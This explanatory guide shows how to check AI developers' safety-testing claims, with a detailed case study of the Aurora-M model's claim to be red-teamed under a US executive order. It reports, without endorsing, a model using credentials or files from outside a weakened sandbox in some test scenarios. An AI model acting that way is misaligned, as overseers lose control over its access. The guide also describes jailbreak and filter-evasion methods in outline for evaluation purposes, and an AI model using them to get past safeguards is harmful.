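# Checking claims that an AI model is safe or has been tested

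## What release documents say about safety testing

A safety claim is a public statement that an AI model is safe, has been tested, or meets a rule. Developers make these claims when they release a model (the trained program behind a chatbot or coding tool), and customers, journalists and officials repeat them, usually without having seen the tests. To check a claim, an outsider reads what the developer published, works out exactly what it asserts, and then looks for the evidence. Working out what is being asserted is often the hard part, because a sentence about safety testing can sound definite while specifying almost nothing.

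### The documents and their readers

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), by Mitchell and colleagues, proposed the model card, a standard document to accompany a trained model, so that people choosing between models could compare them on fairness as well as accuracy. The card was meant to be a page or two long, according to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021). *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) lists its nine sections: basic details, intended use, factors that matter in evaluation, metrics, testing data, training data, numerical results, ethical questions, and caveats and advice. The proposal's two sample cards described a smile detector and a detector of toxic text, according to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022). The nine sections suit narrow tools like these, but none is dedicated to what happens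 when someone tries to make the model misbehave.

That question now takes up much of the system card, which covers the model and its safeguards, such as filters that block certain requests. System cards are long. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the "Preparedness" chapter, on dangerous capabilities, starts on page 71. Readers need to check whether a high score indicates safety or danger. Anthropic wrote in its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that they had the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it had released. That result measures how much the models could do in the wrong hands, so it is a reason for stronger safeguards but not evidence that the safeguards work.

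A data card, also called a datasheet, describes a dataset in the way a model card describes a model. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) says a data card should cover why the dataset was made, how its makers collected it and what they intended it for. Data cards are easy to overlook when checking a safety claim, but safety tests and safety training often use a dataset of harmful prompts, and it then matters who wrote the prompts and why.

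The launch post on the developer's website is probably all that most people read. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with software migrations and the physics of black holes, and the heading "Safety and alignment" comes after coding, cybersecurity and science. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the same heading comes just before pricing. Developers have to shorten a finding that takes pages in a system card to fit it into a launch post, and the qualifications are the natural thing to cut.

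Mitchell and colleagues expected AI practitioners and software developers to use model cards, along with people who know enough machine learning to adapt a model for their own purposes. Regulators read them too. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* records a worry that cards serve these groups better than they serve the people affected by a model's outputs. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), a study of some 32,000 cards, reports that practitioners are coming to prefer cards to academic papers and technical reports as a reference. They are therefore relying heavily on a document written by the model's maker. A position paper, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), reviews earlier research and reports that cards are weak on limitations and evaluation procedures, the parts that someone checking a safety claim most needs.

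### Red-teaming, safety tuning, benchmarks and audits

Red-teaming is a structured attempt to make a system fail or cause harm to find its flaws. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to the US military of the 1960s, where a red team represented the Soviet Union and a blue team the United States. People in computer security adopted the term for exercises in which testers think like an attacker and map where one could get in.

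Testers attack a language model mostly with text. Examples in Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* include giving misleading instructions, setting up a role-play and repeatedly asking in new ways. The testers may be employees or outsiders, and they may write prompts by hand or generate them with another AI model. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) count all of this as red-teaming in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*. In one of their examples, red-teamers got past the defences against sexually explicit pictures in DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, by using "visual synonyms", innocent words for things that look like the forbidden ones. OpenAI reinforced the defences before deploying the system.

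In that story, finding the hole was red-teaming and closing it was a repair. A common repair for language models is safety tuning, which is further training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests or answer them safely. Safety tuning does not test the model. A developer who has done a lot of it has some reason to hope the model is safer, but has no measurement of that until somebody tests the tuned version.

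A benchmark does measure. It is a fixed set of prompts with a fixed way of scoring the answers, and since every model gets the same prompts, the scores are comparable. The price is that a benchmark can only turn up the kinds of failure its makers thought of, whereas a red team sees what the model does and tries something else. The border between them is porous. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI builds automated evaluations out of red-teamers' findings, so that a prompt which began as a live attack ends up as a benchmark item. The same prompt can also end up as training material for safety tuning. People may go on calling it "red-teaming data" the whole way, long after anyone was attacking anything. (Something like this happened with Aurora-M, a 2024 open model that its developers announced as red-teamed according to a US executive order, although most prompts in its safety dataset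 came from an earlier Anthropic dataset.)

Unlike all of these, an audit has a stated standard and an outside party who checks the developer against it. Red-teaming has no built-in pass mark. It produces a list of flaws, and a short list can mean either that the model is sound or that the team was weak. Feffer and colleagues cite an earlier warning by Wood and Duggan that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that treating it as one may reduce how much information people share about vulnerabilities. A likely reason is that staff who expect a verdict have a motive to keep quiet about weaknesses.

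### The six parts of a claim

A full safety claim states which model was tested, for which property, with what test, and by whom, as well as what the result was and what standard it was judged against. An outsider can check each of these six details separately. An invented but familiar example of a safety claim is "Our model was extensively red-teamed."

| Part | What a reader needs | What the invented sentence contains |
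|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, version, and which safeguards were on | "Our model", no version |
| Property | The kind of harm or failure in question | Missing |
| Test | Method, number of attempts, time and tools | "Red-teamed", which covers many methods; "extensively", with no amount |
| Result | How often attacks worked, or which flaws turned up | Missing |
| Standard | The threshold or comparison that makes the result good or bad | Missing |
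| Tester | Employees or outsiders, and what access they had | Missing |

The sentence covers two parts in outline and omits the other four. One omission is who did the testing, which the passive verb makes easy to miss. The most important omission is the result, because the sentence would be true whether the model withstood every attack or gave way to all of them.

"Extensively" doesn't fill that gap, because it describes only the effort put into testing. Some more exact statements have the same limit. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported spending over 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, meaning single attacks that unlock many different harmful requests. The hours are in "A100e" units, which convert the work to one standard type of chip, and they equal about eighty years on a single chip. It is good to know that a developer made this effort, but the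 figure would be the same whether the search had found no jailbreaks or fifty.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* makes a more complete claim. Distillation here means training a rival model on another model's outputs. OpenAI tested whether attackers could extract its models' "protected reasoning", the intermediate steps a model generates on the way to an answer. The average attack success rate (the share of attacks that worked) was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards.

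This example fills in nearly every entry in the table. It names the models and their safeguards. The property tested is narrow and clear: whether an attacker can recover reasoning that the model generated for an earlier prompt. OpenAI ran the test itself, using an adaptive evaluation with automated red-teaming, and gave numerical results for the new model and the older one. A careful reader would still ask how many attacks the percentages are based on. The model and the safeguards changed together, so the improvement can only be attributed to the combination. The 0.2% also doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra is "safe", because the test didn't cover other risks, such as requests for help with a weapon.

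Claims about safety testing often go wrong by mismatching details, such as which version was tested or who ran the test. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, but Fable, the widely available version, has stricter safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), three outside bodies tested the underlying model before release: the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), METR (a research group that evaluates AI models) and Frontier Design. A test of the underlying model is not a test of Fable with its filters on. The article also reports Anthropic's own test of escapes from a sandbox, a closed computing environment. The sandbox was deliberately weakened, and Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios. A hurried reader could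 easily attribute that result to the three outside bodies.

Ahmad and colleagues list examples of what a developer might disclose about a red-teaming exercise, including which versions of the model the testers had and when, the categories of testing, the testers' backgrounds, and selected findings that influenced decisions. A developer who published all of this would show fairly clearly which model was tested, for what, and by whom, but the examples don't include an overall result.

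### False, misleading and unsupported claims

An incomplete claim is not necessarily false. Varying the facts behind the earlier invented sentence helps to show this.

The claim "our model was extensively red-teamed" is false if the developer bought a set of harmful prompts and used it for safety tuning, but nobody ever attacked the model. To show this, a checker needs positive evidence of what the developer did instead. The developer's own technical report is often the best place to find it.

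Suppose a red team did attack the model for two months and got harmful answers most of the time, and the developer released the model unchanged. The sentence is true, but it would mislead most readers by omission. To show that a claim misleads in this way, a checker has to find the missing fact and argue that it would have changed a reasonable reader's conclusion. Many omissions are harmless. For example, few people would feel deceived if a launch post left out the testers' hourly pay.

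If the developer has published no report or figures and named no tester, the claim that it tested the model is unsupported, though it may well be true. An outsider can check for published evidence by searching the system card and its addenda, any technical report and the pages of the datasets involved. Finding none doesn't show that the claim is false, because developers sometimes withhold evidence of real tests. For example, Feffer and colleagues describe red-teaming at Anthropic on national-security risks whose details the company withheld as too sensitive to publish.

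A false claim about testing may be an honest mistake. The person who wrote the launch post may have picked up "red-teamed" from an engineer who used the word for tuning data, and both may have believed what they wrote. Showing that somebody meant to deceive requires evidence of what they knew at the time, such as internal messages, which outsiders seldom have. Outsiders can still correct a false claim without settling whether it was deliberate.

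### How loosely developers and researchers used the word

People could have been confused about what "red-teaming" meant in 2024, when Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published their study of it. They asked in the subtitle whether red-teaming was a "silver bullet or security theater". Security theater means measures that look protective but don't protect much. They examined six red-teaming exercises, 104 research papers, and the comments that companies and members of the public had sent to the US standards agency NIST, which was gathering views on red-teaming under Executive Order 14110.

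The six exercises covered Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, Anthropic's Claude 1 and Claude 2, and several models at a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference. All were called red-teaming, but they had little else in common. Two developers mentioned six or seven months of red-teaming before release, while testers in the crowdsourced exercises spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Some crowdworkers were short of time and kept producing whichever kind of harm was easiest, so harder attacks may have gone untried. One exercise looked specifically for risks to national security, but more of them looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. Some early work that evaluators called red-teaming was closer to open-ended experimenting to learn what a base model could do.

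Reporting varied as much. In three of the six cases the developers published specific examples of harmful behaviour, and in one of those they released all 38,961 attacks. Every exercise found problems, and none led to a decision against release. Releasing the models would be fine if the developers had fixed the problems first, but Feffer and colleagues often could not determine whether they had. They warned that red-teaming could turn into "an approval-stamping process", in which a developer mentions the exercise as an assurance without detailing the problems found or fixed.

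Their survey of papers points the same way, though it is weaker evidence than it looks. They sorted the 104 papers by method:

- 20 relied on people attacking by hand
- 42 combined brute force of this kind with AI
- 14 used algorithms that keep altering a prompt until something breaks
- 28 aimed at a particular weak point, such as a model's poor grasp of less common languages

Feffer and colleagues write that researchers had described all of these as red-teaming. But they also searched for "jailbreak", and they explain in a footnote that they included jailbreaking papers because the techniques are similar in spirit. Some of the variety therefore comes from their broad search. The six exercises and the comments to NIST are better evidence that people use the term loosely. In those comments, even firms with red-teaming experience asked for concrete guidance.

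In the survey, 69 papers covered risks that people disagree about, such as hate speech, whose definition and seriousness depend on context. Only 19 dealt purely with risks that Feffer and colleagues regard as unacceptable in any context, such as leaks of private data. "We red-teamed it for harmful content" can therefore mean quite different things depending on what the testers counted as harmful.

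In all six exercises, red-teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, so the study is not a case against red-teaming. Feffer and colleagues directed the charge of security theater at people who offer red-teaming as the answer to every risk. Their proposed remedy was mostly about reporting. A report should at least state the resources used, whether the exercise met goals fixed beforehand, what the developer did about the findings, and what other evaluations the model went through. A developer could publish most of this without disclosing any dangerous prompts.

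### A system card from late 2026

Developers have since become more careful with the vocabulary, at least in their longest documents. The GPT-6 Astra system card, dated September 3, 2026, has separate headings for "static" jailbreak evaluations, multi-turn ones (where the attack unfolds over several messages), and prompt injection (where the attack is hidden in material the model reads while working). Evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, also have their own headings, so a reader can learn something about who tested what from the table of contents alone.

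In the card's overview, OpenAI also distinguishes three activities that the invented sentence would have combined. The company used new training techniques to make the model more robust, which is safety tuning. It retested the model against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, which is close to a benchmark. It also ran new rounds of automated red-teaming with its latest attackers. From this and other testing, OpenAI concludes that GPT-6 Astra is "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

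"More robust than GPT-5.6 Sol" is a comparison, and a model can be much more robust than its predecessor and still fail more often than a hospital or a school would accept. To find a failure rate, a reader has to go past the overview to the chapter on robustness. OpenAI also reports, as a headline finding, that GPT-6 Astra handles difficult requests more safely than its predecessor did, and describes those requests as "drawn from production and adversarial human red-teaming". Some of the prompts therefore came from red-teaming. If OpenAI stored them and ran both models on them, the test was a benchmark built from red-teaming prompts. Such a benchmark is useful, but someone summarising the card could easily misreport the result by saying that human red-teamers had attacked GPT-6 Astra and found it safer.

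A claim may also be spread over more than one document. OpenAI documented a later model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), so anyone checking a claim about Terra has to establish which document, and which model's tests, it rests on. Release documents may also report unwelcome results that a one-line claim is too short to include. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's admission in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026) that it had seen "regressions in jailbreak resistance" and had adjusted both models' refusal boundaries in response.

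He also describes outside testers who disagreed with the company and with each other. He saw very little progress since GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's own biology tests, while Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found some improvements and some regressions. The statement "Independent experts evaluated the model" would be true but would omit these disagreements.

He says that on launch day OpenAI also softened a passage on AI self-improvement, describing it as something that might someday happen instead of something that is coming. The card's change log helps, but anyone who wants to hold a developer to a specific statement should still save a dated copy of the page.

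## Tracing a compliance claim to the order and the data behind it

Aurora-M is an open language model with 15.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Volunteers from universities and companies built it with the firm Ontocord.AI by further training an existing coding model, StarCoderPlus, on English, Finnish, Hindi, Japanese, Vietnamese and computer code. They released a preview in January 2024. Mishra, Nakamura and colleagues wrote in the launch post that followed, *Aurora-M*, that to their knowledge it was the first open-source model "red teamed according to the Biden-Harris executive order requirements". Nakamura, Mishra and colleagues (2024) made a similar claim that March in the title of the technical paper, *AURORA-M*: "Red-teamed according to the U.S. Executive Order".

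Someone choosing a model for a company or a public office would probably take those words to mean that the US government had set a test and Aurora-M had passed it. An outsider can check this without the developers' help. The order shows what the government asked for, and the provenance of the safety dataset (the record of where it came from, who made it, when and for what purpose) shows much of what the developers did.

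### What the order asked of developers

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The official text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), is 36 pages long. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), an unofficial plain-text copy in an online collection of AI laws and policies, is easier to search.

Section 3(d) defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...". Under the definition, dedicated red teams "most often" do this work, using adversarial methods to look for harmful outputs, unexpected behaviour, limitations and ways to misuse the system. The definition does not include training the model, so safety tuning alone would not count as red-teaming.

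Section 3(k) of the order defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, and is useful in a wide range of contexts. It must also perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it performs very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. Safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, don't take it out of this category.

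These definitions impose no duties on their own, but in section 4.2 the president told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing dual-use foundation models or intended to. The companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights, how the weights were protected, and how the model performed in red-team tests "based on guidance developed by NIST", the federal standards agency.

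That guidance did not yet exist. Section 4.1 gave NIST 270 days to establish red-teaming guidelines, which put the deadline at July 26, 2024, six months after the Aurora-M preview and about four months after the paper. The order did include a stopgap. Until NIST finished, a company's report had to include the results of any red-teaming it had carried out on a short list of subjects:

- making it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
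- discovering software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- the possibility that a model could replicate or spread itself

The stopgap covered tests that a company had already chosen to run. It didn't prescribe prompts or methods, and section 4.2 set no minimum score, so there was no test for Aurora-M or any other model to pass in early 2024. A company within the order's scope could comply by sending its report to the Commerce Department, even if the results it honestly reported were bad.

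A passage in the launch post may explain how "requirements" got into the claim. Mishra and colleagues present the passage as their reading of the order's "red teaming requirements", but the two provisions they quote, sections 3(d) and 3(k), are definitions. They don't quote section 4.2. Tracing the claim from the technical paper takes an extra step, because Nakamura and colleagues cite a White House fact sheet that summarizes the order for the public, rather than the order itself.

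### Whether the order covered Aurora-M

The next thing to establish is whether the reporting duty applied to this model at all. The order left it to the Secretary of Commerce to set the technical conditions, and supplied an interim rule for the meantime. Under the interim rule, the duty covered any model whose developer used more than 10²⁶ operations of computing power to train it. (In AGORA's plain-text copy the superscript has dropped out and the threshold reads "1026", a number that any pocket calculator could exceed. This is a good reason to check figures in a copy against the official publication.)

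The developers didn't publish a count of operations, but an outsider can estimate one from two numbers that they did publish. The usual approximation for language models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads in training). The 6 comes from the work done for each token. Running the model forward takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

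Mishra and colleagues give 15.5 billion parameters and a total of about 2 trillion tokens, including the earlier training of StarCoderPlus. The estimate is therefore

6 × (15.5 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.9 × 10²³ operations.

The threshold was some 540 times the compute used to train Aurora-M on all 2 trillion tokens. The Aurora-M developers added only 435 billion of those tokens, which took about 4 × 10²² operations, or roughly 1/2,500 of the threshold.

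The inputs to this estimate can be cross-checked. Nakamura and colleagues report that each training step processed 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens. The launch post gives 90,000 steps for the first stage and 14,000 for the second. Multiplying the tokens per step by the total number of steps gives 436 billion tokens, almost exactly the stated 435 billion.

The hardware figures support the same conclusion. The developers used 128 AMD MI250X chips, for 48 days according to the paper and for 74 days "with server downtime" according to the post. AMD rates the chip at a peak of about 383 trillion operations a second for this kind of arithmetic. If every chip had run at that peak for all 74 days, which never happens in practice, the run would have used about 3 × 10²³ operations, still hundreds of times too few. The formula could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten without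 changing the conclusion.

The interim rule also had a lower threshold of 10²³ operations, which a checker could mistakenly apply to Aurora-M because the model's estimated total is above it. That threshold was for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Aurora-M's training data included some chemical formulae among a great deal of ordinary text and code, so the lower threshold doesn't apply.

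The interim test for reporting was computing power, and on the compute figures alone, the duty almost certainly did not cover Aurora-M. The definition in section 3(k) gives further reason to doubt that it applied. The phrase "at least tens of billions" of parameters suggests a model larger than Aurora-M, which has 15.5 billion, though this is arguable. The condition about dangerous abilities is harder for an outsider to judge. The developers thought a model of this size was incapable of the more novel threats, such as spreading copies of itself. They also wrote on the Aurora-M dataset card that it was "unclear" whether the model met the definition.

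President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, through section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, according to the notes to the US Code in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. Another order (Federal Register, 2025) required White House officials to review the policies, regulations and other actions that agencies had taken under the revoked one. The revocation doesn't affect whether the developers described their work accurately in 2024, but anyone who repeats the claim today, for example in a procurement form, is citing an order that is no longer in force.

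### Where the prompts came from

The developers assembled their safety dataset themselves, largely from older material, and described how in some detail on the Aurora-M dataset card. In the paper they called it the "Biden-Harris Redteam Dataset", so someone who saw only the name might think the government had written or approved it.

Each entry in the dataset pairs an instruction, often a harmful request, with a response for the model to imitate. The developers report that 70% of the instructions came from data that Anthropic had published. They began with roughly 170,000 instructions and selected about 4,000 that related to some of the order's concerns.

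They cite two Anthropic papers from 2022 as the source of this material. Bai and colleagues, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected people's preferences between pairs of answers. Ganguli and colleagues, in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, collected transcripts of people attacking Anthropic's models. These are the same 38,961 attacks that Feffer and colleagues counted in their survey of red-teaming exercises. According to the datasheet for the transcripts, Ganguli and colleagues collected them to analyse and address potential harms in large language models through adversarial testing.

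Both papers appeared more than a year before President Biden signed the order, so nobody wrote these prompts to meet it. Nobody wrote them to attack Aurora-M either, because that project only began in the spring of 2023. The transcripts record real red-teaming of Anthropic's systems.

Reusing old prompts is reasonable. A request for help stealing someone's bank details was harmful in 2022 and still is, and writing thousands of new prompts would have taken time that a volunteer project could spend better elsewhere. Relabelling is a problem, because it means presenting a dataset or test made for one purpose as evidence for a different claim without showing that it fits. To decide whether that happened here, a checker needs to know how the developers changed the Anthropic material and what they used it for.

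Nakamura and colleagues kept only the first human message of each conversation they selected. This is a convenient way to turn a conversation into a single instruction, but it drops the follow-up messages in which an attacker adapts to the model's answers.

The developers then replaced all the answers. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote first drafts, an early checkpoint of Aurora-M (a saved version of the model's weights) rephrased and expanded them, and people edited the results into refusals with explanations. One question on the dataset card is where the boxer Mike Tyson has a bank account. The model's answer in the Anthropic data named a bank in Chicago, and the new answer is a polite refusal to discuss anybody's bank details.

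That small change shows that the dataset is meant for training. The Anthropic transcript records what a model did under attack, whereas the new pair gives an answer for a model to learn from. Aurora-M helped write the answers, but they still aren't test results, because the developers had it continue drafts that GPT-4 had already made safe. They said their aim was to produce training text in the model's own style. The answers are therefore weak evidence of how Aurora-M would have responded to the same requests on its own.

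### The parts written for the order

The label has some basis, because the rest of the dataset includes material that the developers wrote with the order in front of them. The dataset card lists six subsets:

| Subset | Pairs | Origin of the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| General safety | 3,997 | Mostly Anthropic's data, with some added attacks |
| Crime, bias, privacy and hacking | 565 | A filtered version of the general subset, with added prompts on caste and other bias |
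| Specific concerns of the order | 362 | New |
| CBRN | 1,080 | New, built from templates |
| Local laws and customs | 157 | New, some of them not in English |
| Later adversarial set | 120 | Mostly altered versions of the other prompts; played no part in training Aurora-M |

The 362 prompts on specific concerns cover illegal acts, malware, whether the model is open about being an AI, and requests for professional advice. A few ask how to copy the model itself. The developers took that subject from the order, though they thought their model very unlikely to manage it. They also added harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to make a bomb in the video game Minecraft, so that the model would learn the difference.

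The CBRN subset is the largest piece of new work, and most of its answers are refusals. For technology with both peaceful and military uses, the developers chose to have the model give a warning and then some high-level information. They wrote that this policy "may change as we have more guidance from the US government". In the launch post, they described the model as red-teamed to the government's requirements, but they had written their own policy on nuclear technology because the government had not supplied one, and they were still waiting for it at the time.

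Together the two subsets contain 1,442 pairs, about 23% of the 6,161 pairs in the five subsets that existed when the developers trained the model. The subset on local laws and customs is more loosely connected to the order, since the developers say it was inspired by a passage about AI benefiting the whole world. Including it raises the share to 26%.

These totals don't quite match the paper. In March 2024 Nakamura and colleagues described the dataset as "approximately 5000" pairs, and the later version of the paper gives 5,000. The five subsets contain over a thousand more, possibly for several reasons. The 565 pairs are a filtered version of the 3,997, so some prompts probably appear twice. Without the 565, the total is 5,596. The launch post also mentions a "train split", which suggests that the developers held some pairs back, and they may have added or removed material before publishing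 the dataset.

Finding a combination of subsets that fits proves very little, because six numbers can be combined in many ways. Leaving out the CBRN subset gives 5,081, which looks like a solution, but the general and CBRN subsets alone give 5,077. The sensible course is to report that the counts differ and ask the developers which pairs they used.

The 70% figure is better supported. If every pair in the two subsets based on Anthropic's data came from Anthropic, its share of the 6,161 would be 74%, or 65% counting only the general subset. Both subsets contain some added prompts and they overlap, so a true share of around 70% is plausible. An outsider could get the exact share by downloading the dataset and matching its instructions against Anthropic's.

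The subset descriptions also qualify Nakamura and colleagues' claim, in the paper's abstract, that Aurora-M is the first open multilingual model tuned on "human-reviewed safety instructions". On the dataset card, the developers explain that they made only spot checks and minor edits to the CBRN subset, since most of its answers were simple refusals. That was a reasonable use of volunteers' time, but it means the review was thinnest on the order's gravest concern. In the subset on local laws, they found at least one wrong answer only after training the model.

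### The dataset trained the model, and a different set tested it

The Aurora-M developers used their safety dataset for training, and by "red-teamed" they meant that the model had been through safety tuning. The launch post lists three models for release, including "Biden-Harris red teamed", which they had fine-tuned on instruction data mixed with the safety dataset. In the paper, Nakamura and colleagues likewise refer to "our Biden-Harris red-teamed model obtained by instruction-tuning" the base version.

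This differs from the activity defined in section 3(d), although the developers had quoted that definition themselves. They describe red-teaming more broadly on the Aurora-M dataset card, as a cycle of evaluating a model, improving it and evaluating it again, in which harmful outputs are used for further training. The term is often used this way, but a developer who invokes the order is relying on its definition, which covers only the evaluation.

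The developers also evaluated the model on a separate set of prompts. Nakamura and colleagues wrote 40 prompts in English on privacy, misinformation, the promotion of harm, malware, CBRN weapons, illegal acts and cyberattacks, then translated them into six more languages, for a total of 280. Four authors scored the model's answers from before and after tuning. One of them had also helped edit the training answers. The team also ran some existing public safety benchmarks and reported that the tuned model was considerably less harmful than the base version.

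This small test is the best evidence for the claim that the model was "red-teamed". It was structured, it looked for harmful outputs, and it found weaknesses, since the developers reported that the model could still improve on dual-use CBRN questions, cyberattacks and privacy. The order's definition doesn't require a dedicated red team or a minimum size, so one could argue that 40 prompts meet it. But the test was still modest, and a fixed list of prompts is closer to a benchmark. Self-replication was also missing from the test's seven categories, although it was on the order's stopgap list and in the tuning data.

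Outsiders can't easily repeat the test. On the Aurora-M dataset card, the developers write that they are still deciding how to release the 40 prompts and will meanwhile share them on request with open-source red-teaming researchers. Their caution is reasonable because a public test soon ends up in other models' training data and stops being informative. As a result, the public files under the "red-team" name are nearly all training data. The developers warn in capital letters that the 120 newer adversarial prompts are not the missing test.

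### How the wording changed

The developers described the link between Aurora-M and the order differently in each of four documents:

| Document | Date | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Launch post, Mishra and colleagues | 2024 | "red teamed according to the Biden-Harris executive order requirements" |
| First paper, Nakamura and colleagues | March 2024 | "Red-teamed according to the U.S. Executive Order" (title) |
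| Dataset card, Aurora-M | Updated in or after January 2025 | "focusing on concerns in White House Executive Order 14110" |
| Conference paper, Nakamura and colleagues | 2025 | "Open Source Continual Pre-training for Multilingual Language and Code" (title) |

The most important difference is the change from "requirements" to "concerns." A developer can meet or fail to meet a requirement, whereas a concern is a subject that worried the people who wrote the order, and anyone can write prompts about it. The dataset card's wording is accurate, and there would be little to correct if the developers had used it from the start.

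The title of the paper's 2025 version, for the computational linguistics conference COLING, no longer mentions the order or red-teaming. The new title suits a paper that is mainly about training a multilingual model, and the change is not an admission that the earlier claim was wrong. In the introduction, Nakamura and colleagues still write that their tuning "aligns with the specific safety and security guidelines outlined in the Order", and in the conclusion they describe themselves as adhering to its "safety guidelines". The order told NIST to write guidelines for red-teaming but did not outline any itself. A checker who compared only the two titles would conclude that the developers had dropped the claim, when they had moved it into the body of the paper.

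The developers are most candid on the dataset card, where they write that NIST and the other agencies had not set specific red-teaming guidelines, that they believed the reporting duty applied only to dual-use foundation models, and that they had red-teamed Aurora-M "as an exercise" with the order's concerns in mind. The launch post includes none of these caveats. One copy of the card showed 44 downloads in the previous month, so the caveats probably reached far fewer people than the headline did. A checker could use the edit history on Hugging Face, which hosts the card, to find out whether the caveats were already there when the developers announced the model.

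### How far the label went beyond the evidence

The developers deserve credit for making this traceable. They named Anthropic as a source in the launch post. They published most of their safety data, broke it down by origin, reported where the model was still weak, and stated their doubts about whether the order applied. Many larger developers disclose much less about their safety data, and a checker can't find a mismatch in unpublished data. The developers also acknowledged in the paper that they had followed a US-centred standard and that later work should look at other jurisdictions.

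Read charitably, the label "according to the order" could mean "using the order's list of concerns as a guide", and the new subsets and the 40-prompt test support that claim. The title of the first paper can just about be read this way. The launch post can't, because the word "requirements" implies that the developers had an obligation and met it.

Read literally, the label was wrong about the government's role and imprecise about the developers' work. No official red-teaming standard existed when the developers announced the model. The order's reporting duty almost certainly didn't cover Aurora-M, and a company it did cover would have had to report its results without having to reach a particular score. The developers' "red-teaming" was mostly safety tuning on a dataset whose prompts came mostly from Anthropic, plus a small test of their own to check the effect. The evidence supports a claim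 that they tuned a model with the order's concerns in mind and found it less harmful afterwards, but not a claim of compliance.

None of this shows that anyone meant to mislead. People who set out to deceive don't usually publish the caveats that undo the claim.

### Steps for tracing other claims

The same method works for other claims that a model meets a rule. A reader can do most of it in a few hours without access to the model.

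1. Copy the claim word for word from every document in which the developer makes it, with the dates, and save the pages.
2. Read the rule itself, in the official publication if possible. Find the passage that imposes a duty, and don't mistake a definition for one.
3. Establish whether the rule was in force on the date of the claim, whether any test or guidance that it mentions existed yet, and whether anyone has since revoked it.
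4. Check whether the rule covers this developer and this model. Where it has a numerical threshold, estimate the number from published figures and note how wrong the estimate would have to be to change the answer.
5. Find the data card for each dataset behind the claim, and list the parts with their sizes and origins.
6. Follow borrowed data back to its first publication. Note who made it, when, for what purpose and, if it records attacks, which model they were attacking.
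7. Write down what the developer changed, including which parts of the original they kept and who or what wrote the answers.
8. Sort the datasets by use, and don't count training data as a test.
9. Add up the counts and compare them across documents. Where they disagree, report the difference and ask the developer about it before guessing at the cause.
10. Look for caveats in the less prominent documents, and check the edit history to see when they appeared.
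11. Write out the strongest claim that the evidence would support, and compare it with the one that the developer made.

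## Judging whether a test measures what the claim says

A developer can describe a test accurately and still claim more than the test could show. To catch this, a reader has to compare the property named in the claim with the tasks the model was given.

Construct validity is how well a test measures the property people use it to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe a trait such as extraversion directly and have to infer it from people's answers. Safety can't be observed directly either, so developers choose prompts or tasks to stand for it, and they may choose badly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a test's construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading.

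### Refusing to help and being unable to help

Suppose a developer says that its model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, and reports that the model refused 99% of several hundred harmful requests. If those requests asked outright for weapon-making instructions, the score shows only that the model refuses when the purpose is obvious. Someone with laboratory training wouldn't ask so directly, and could instead avoid mentioning a weapon, ask why a procedure keeps failing, and spread the questions over several conversations.

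A refusal also reveals little about what the model knows. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that models' scores on WMDP rose almost in step with their general ability. WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. A new model can therefore be better at refusing than the old one but more useful to anyone who gets past the refusals.

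Knowledge tests can make a model seem more dangerous than it is. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes a dispute over models that score in the top 1% of Biology Olympiad entrants. Sceptics say these tests reward knowledge of facts anyone could look up, which falls far short of the expertise needed to design a weapon.

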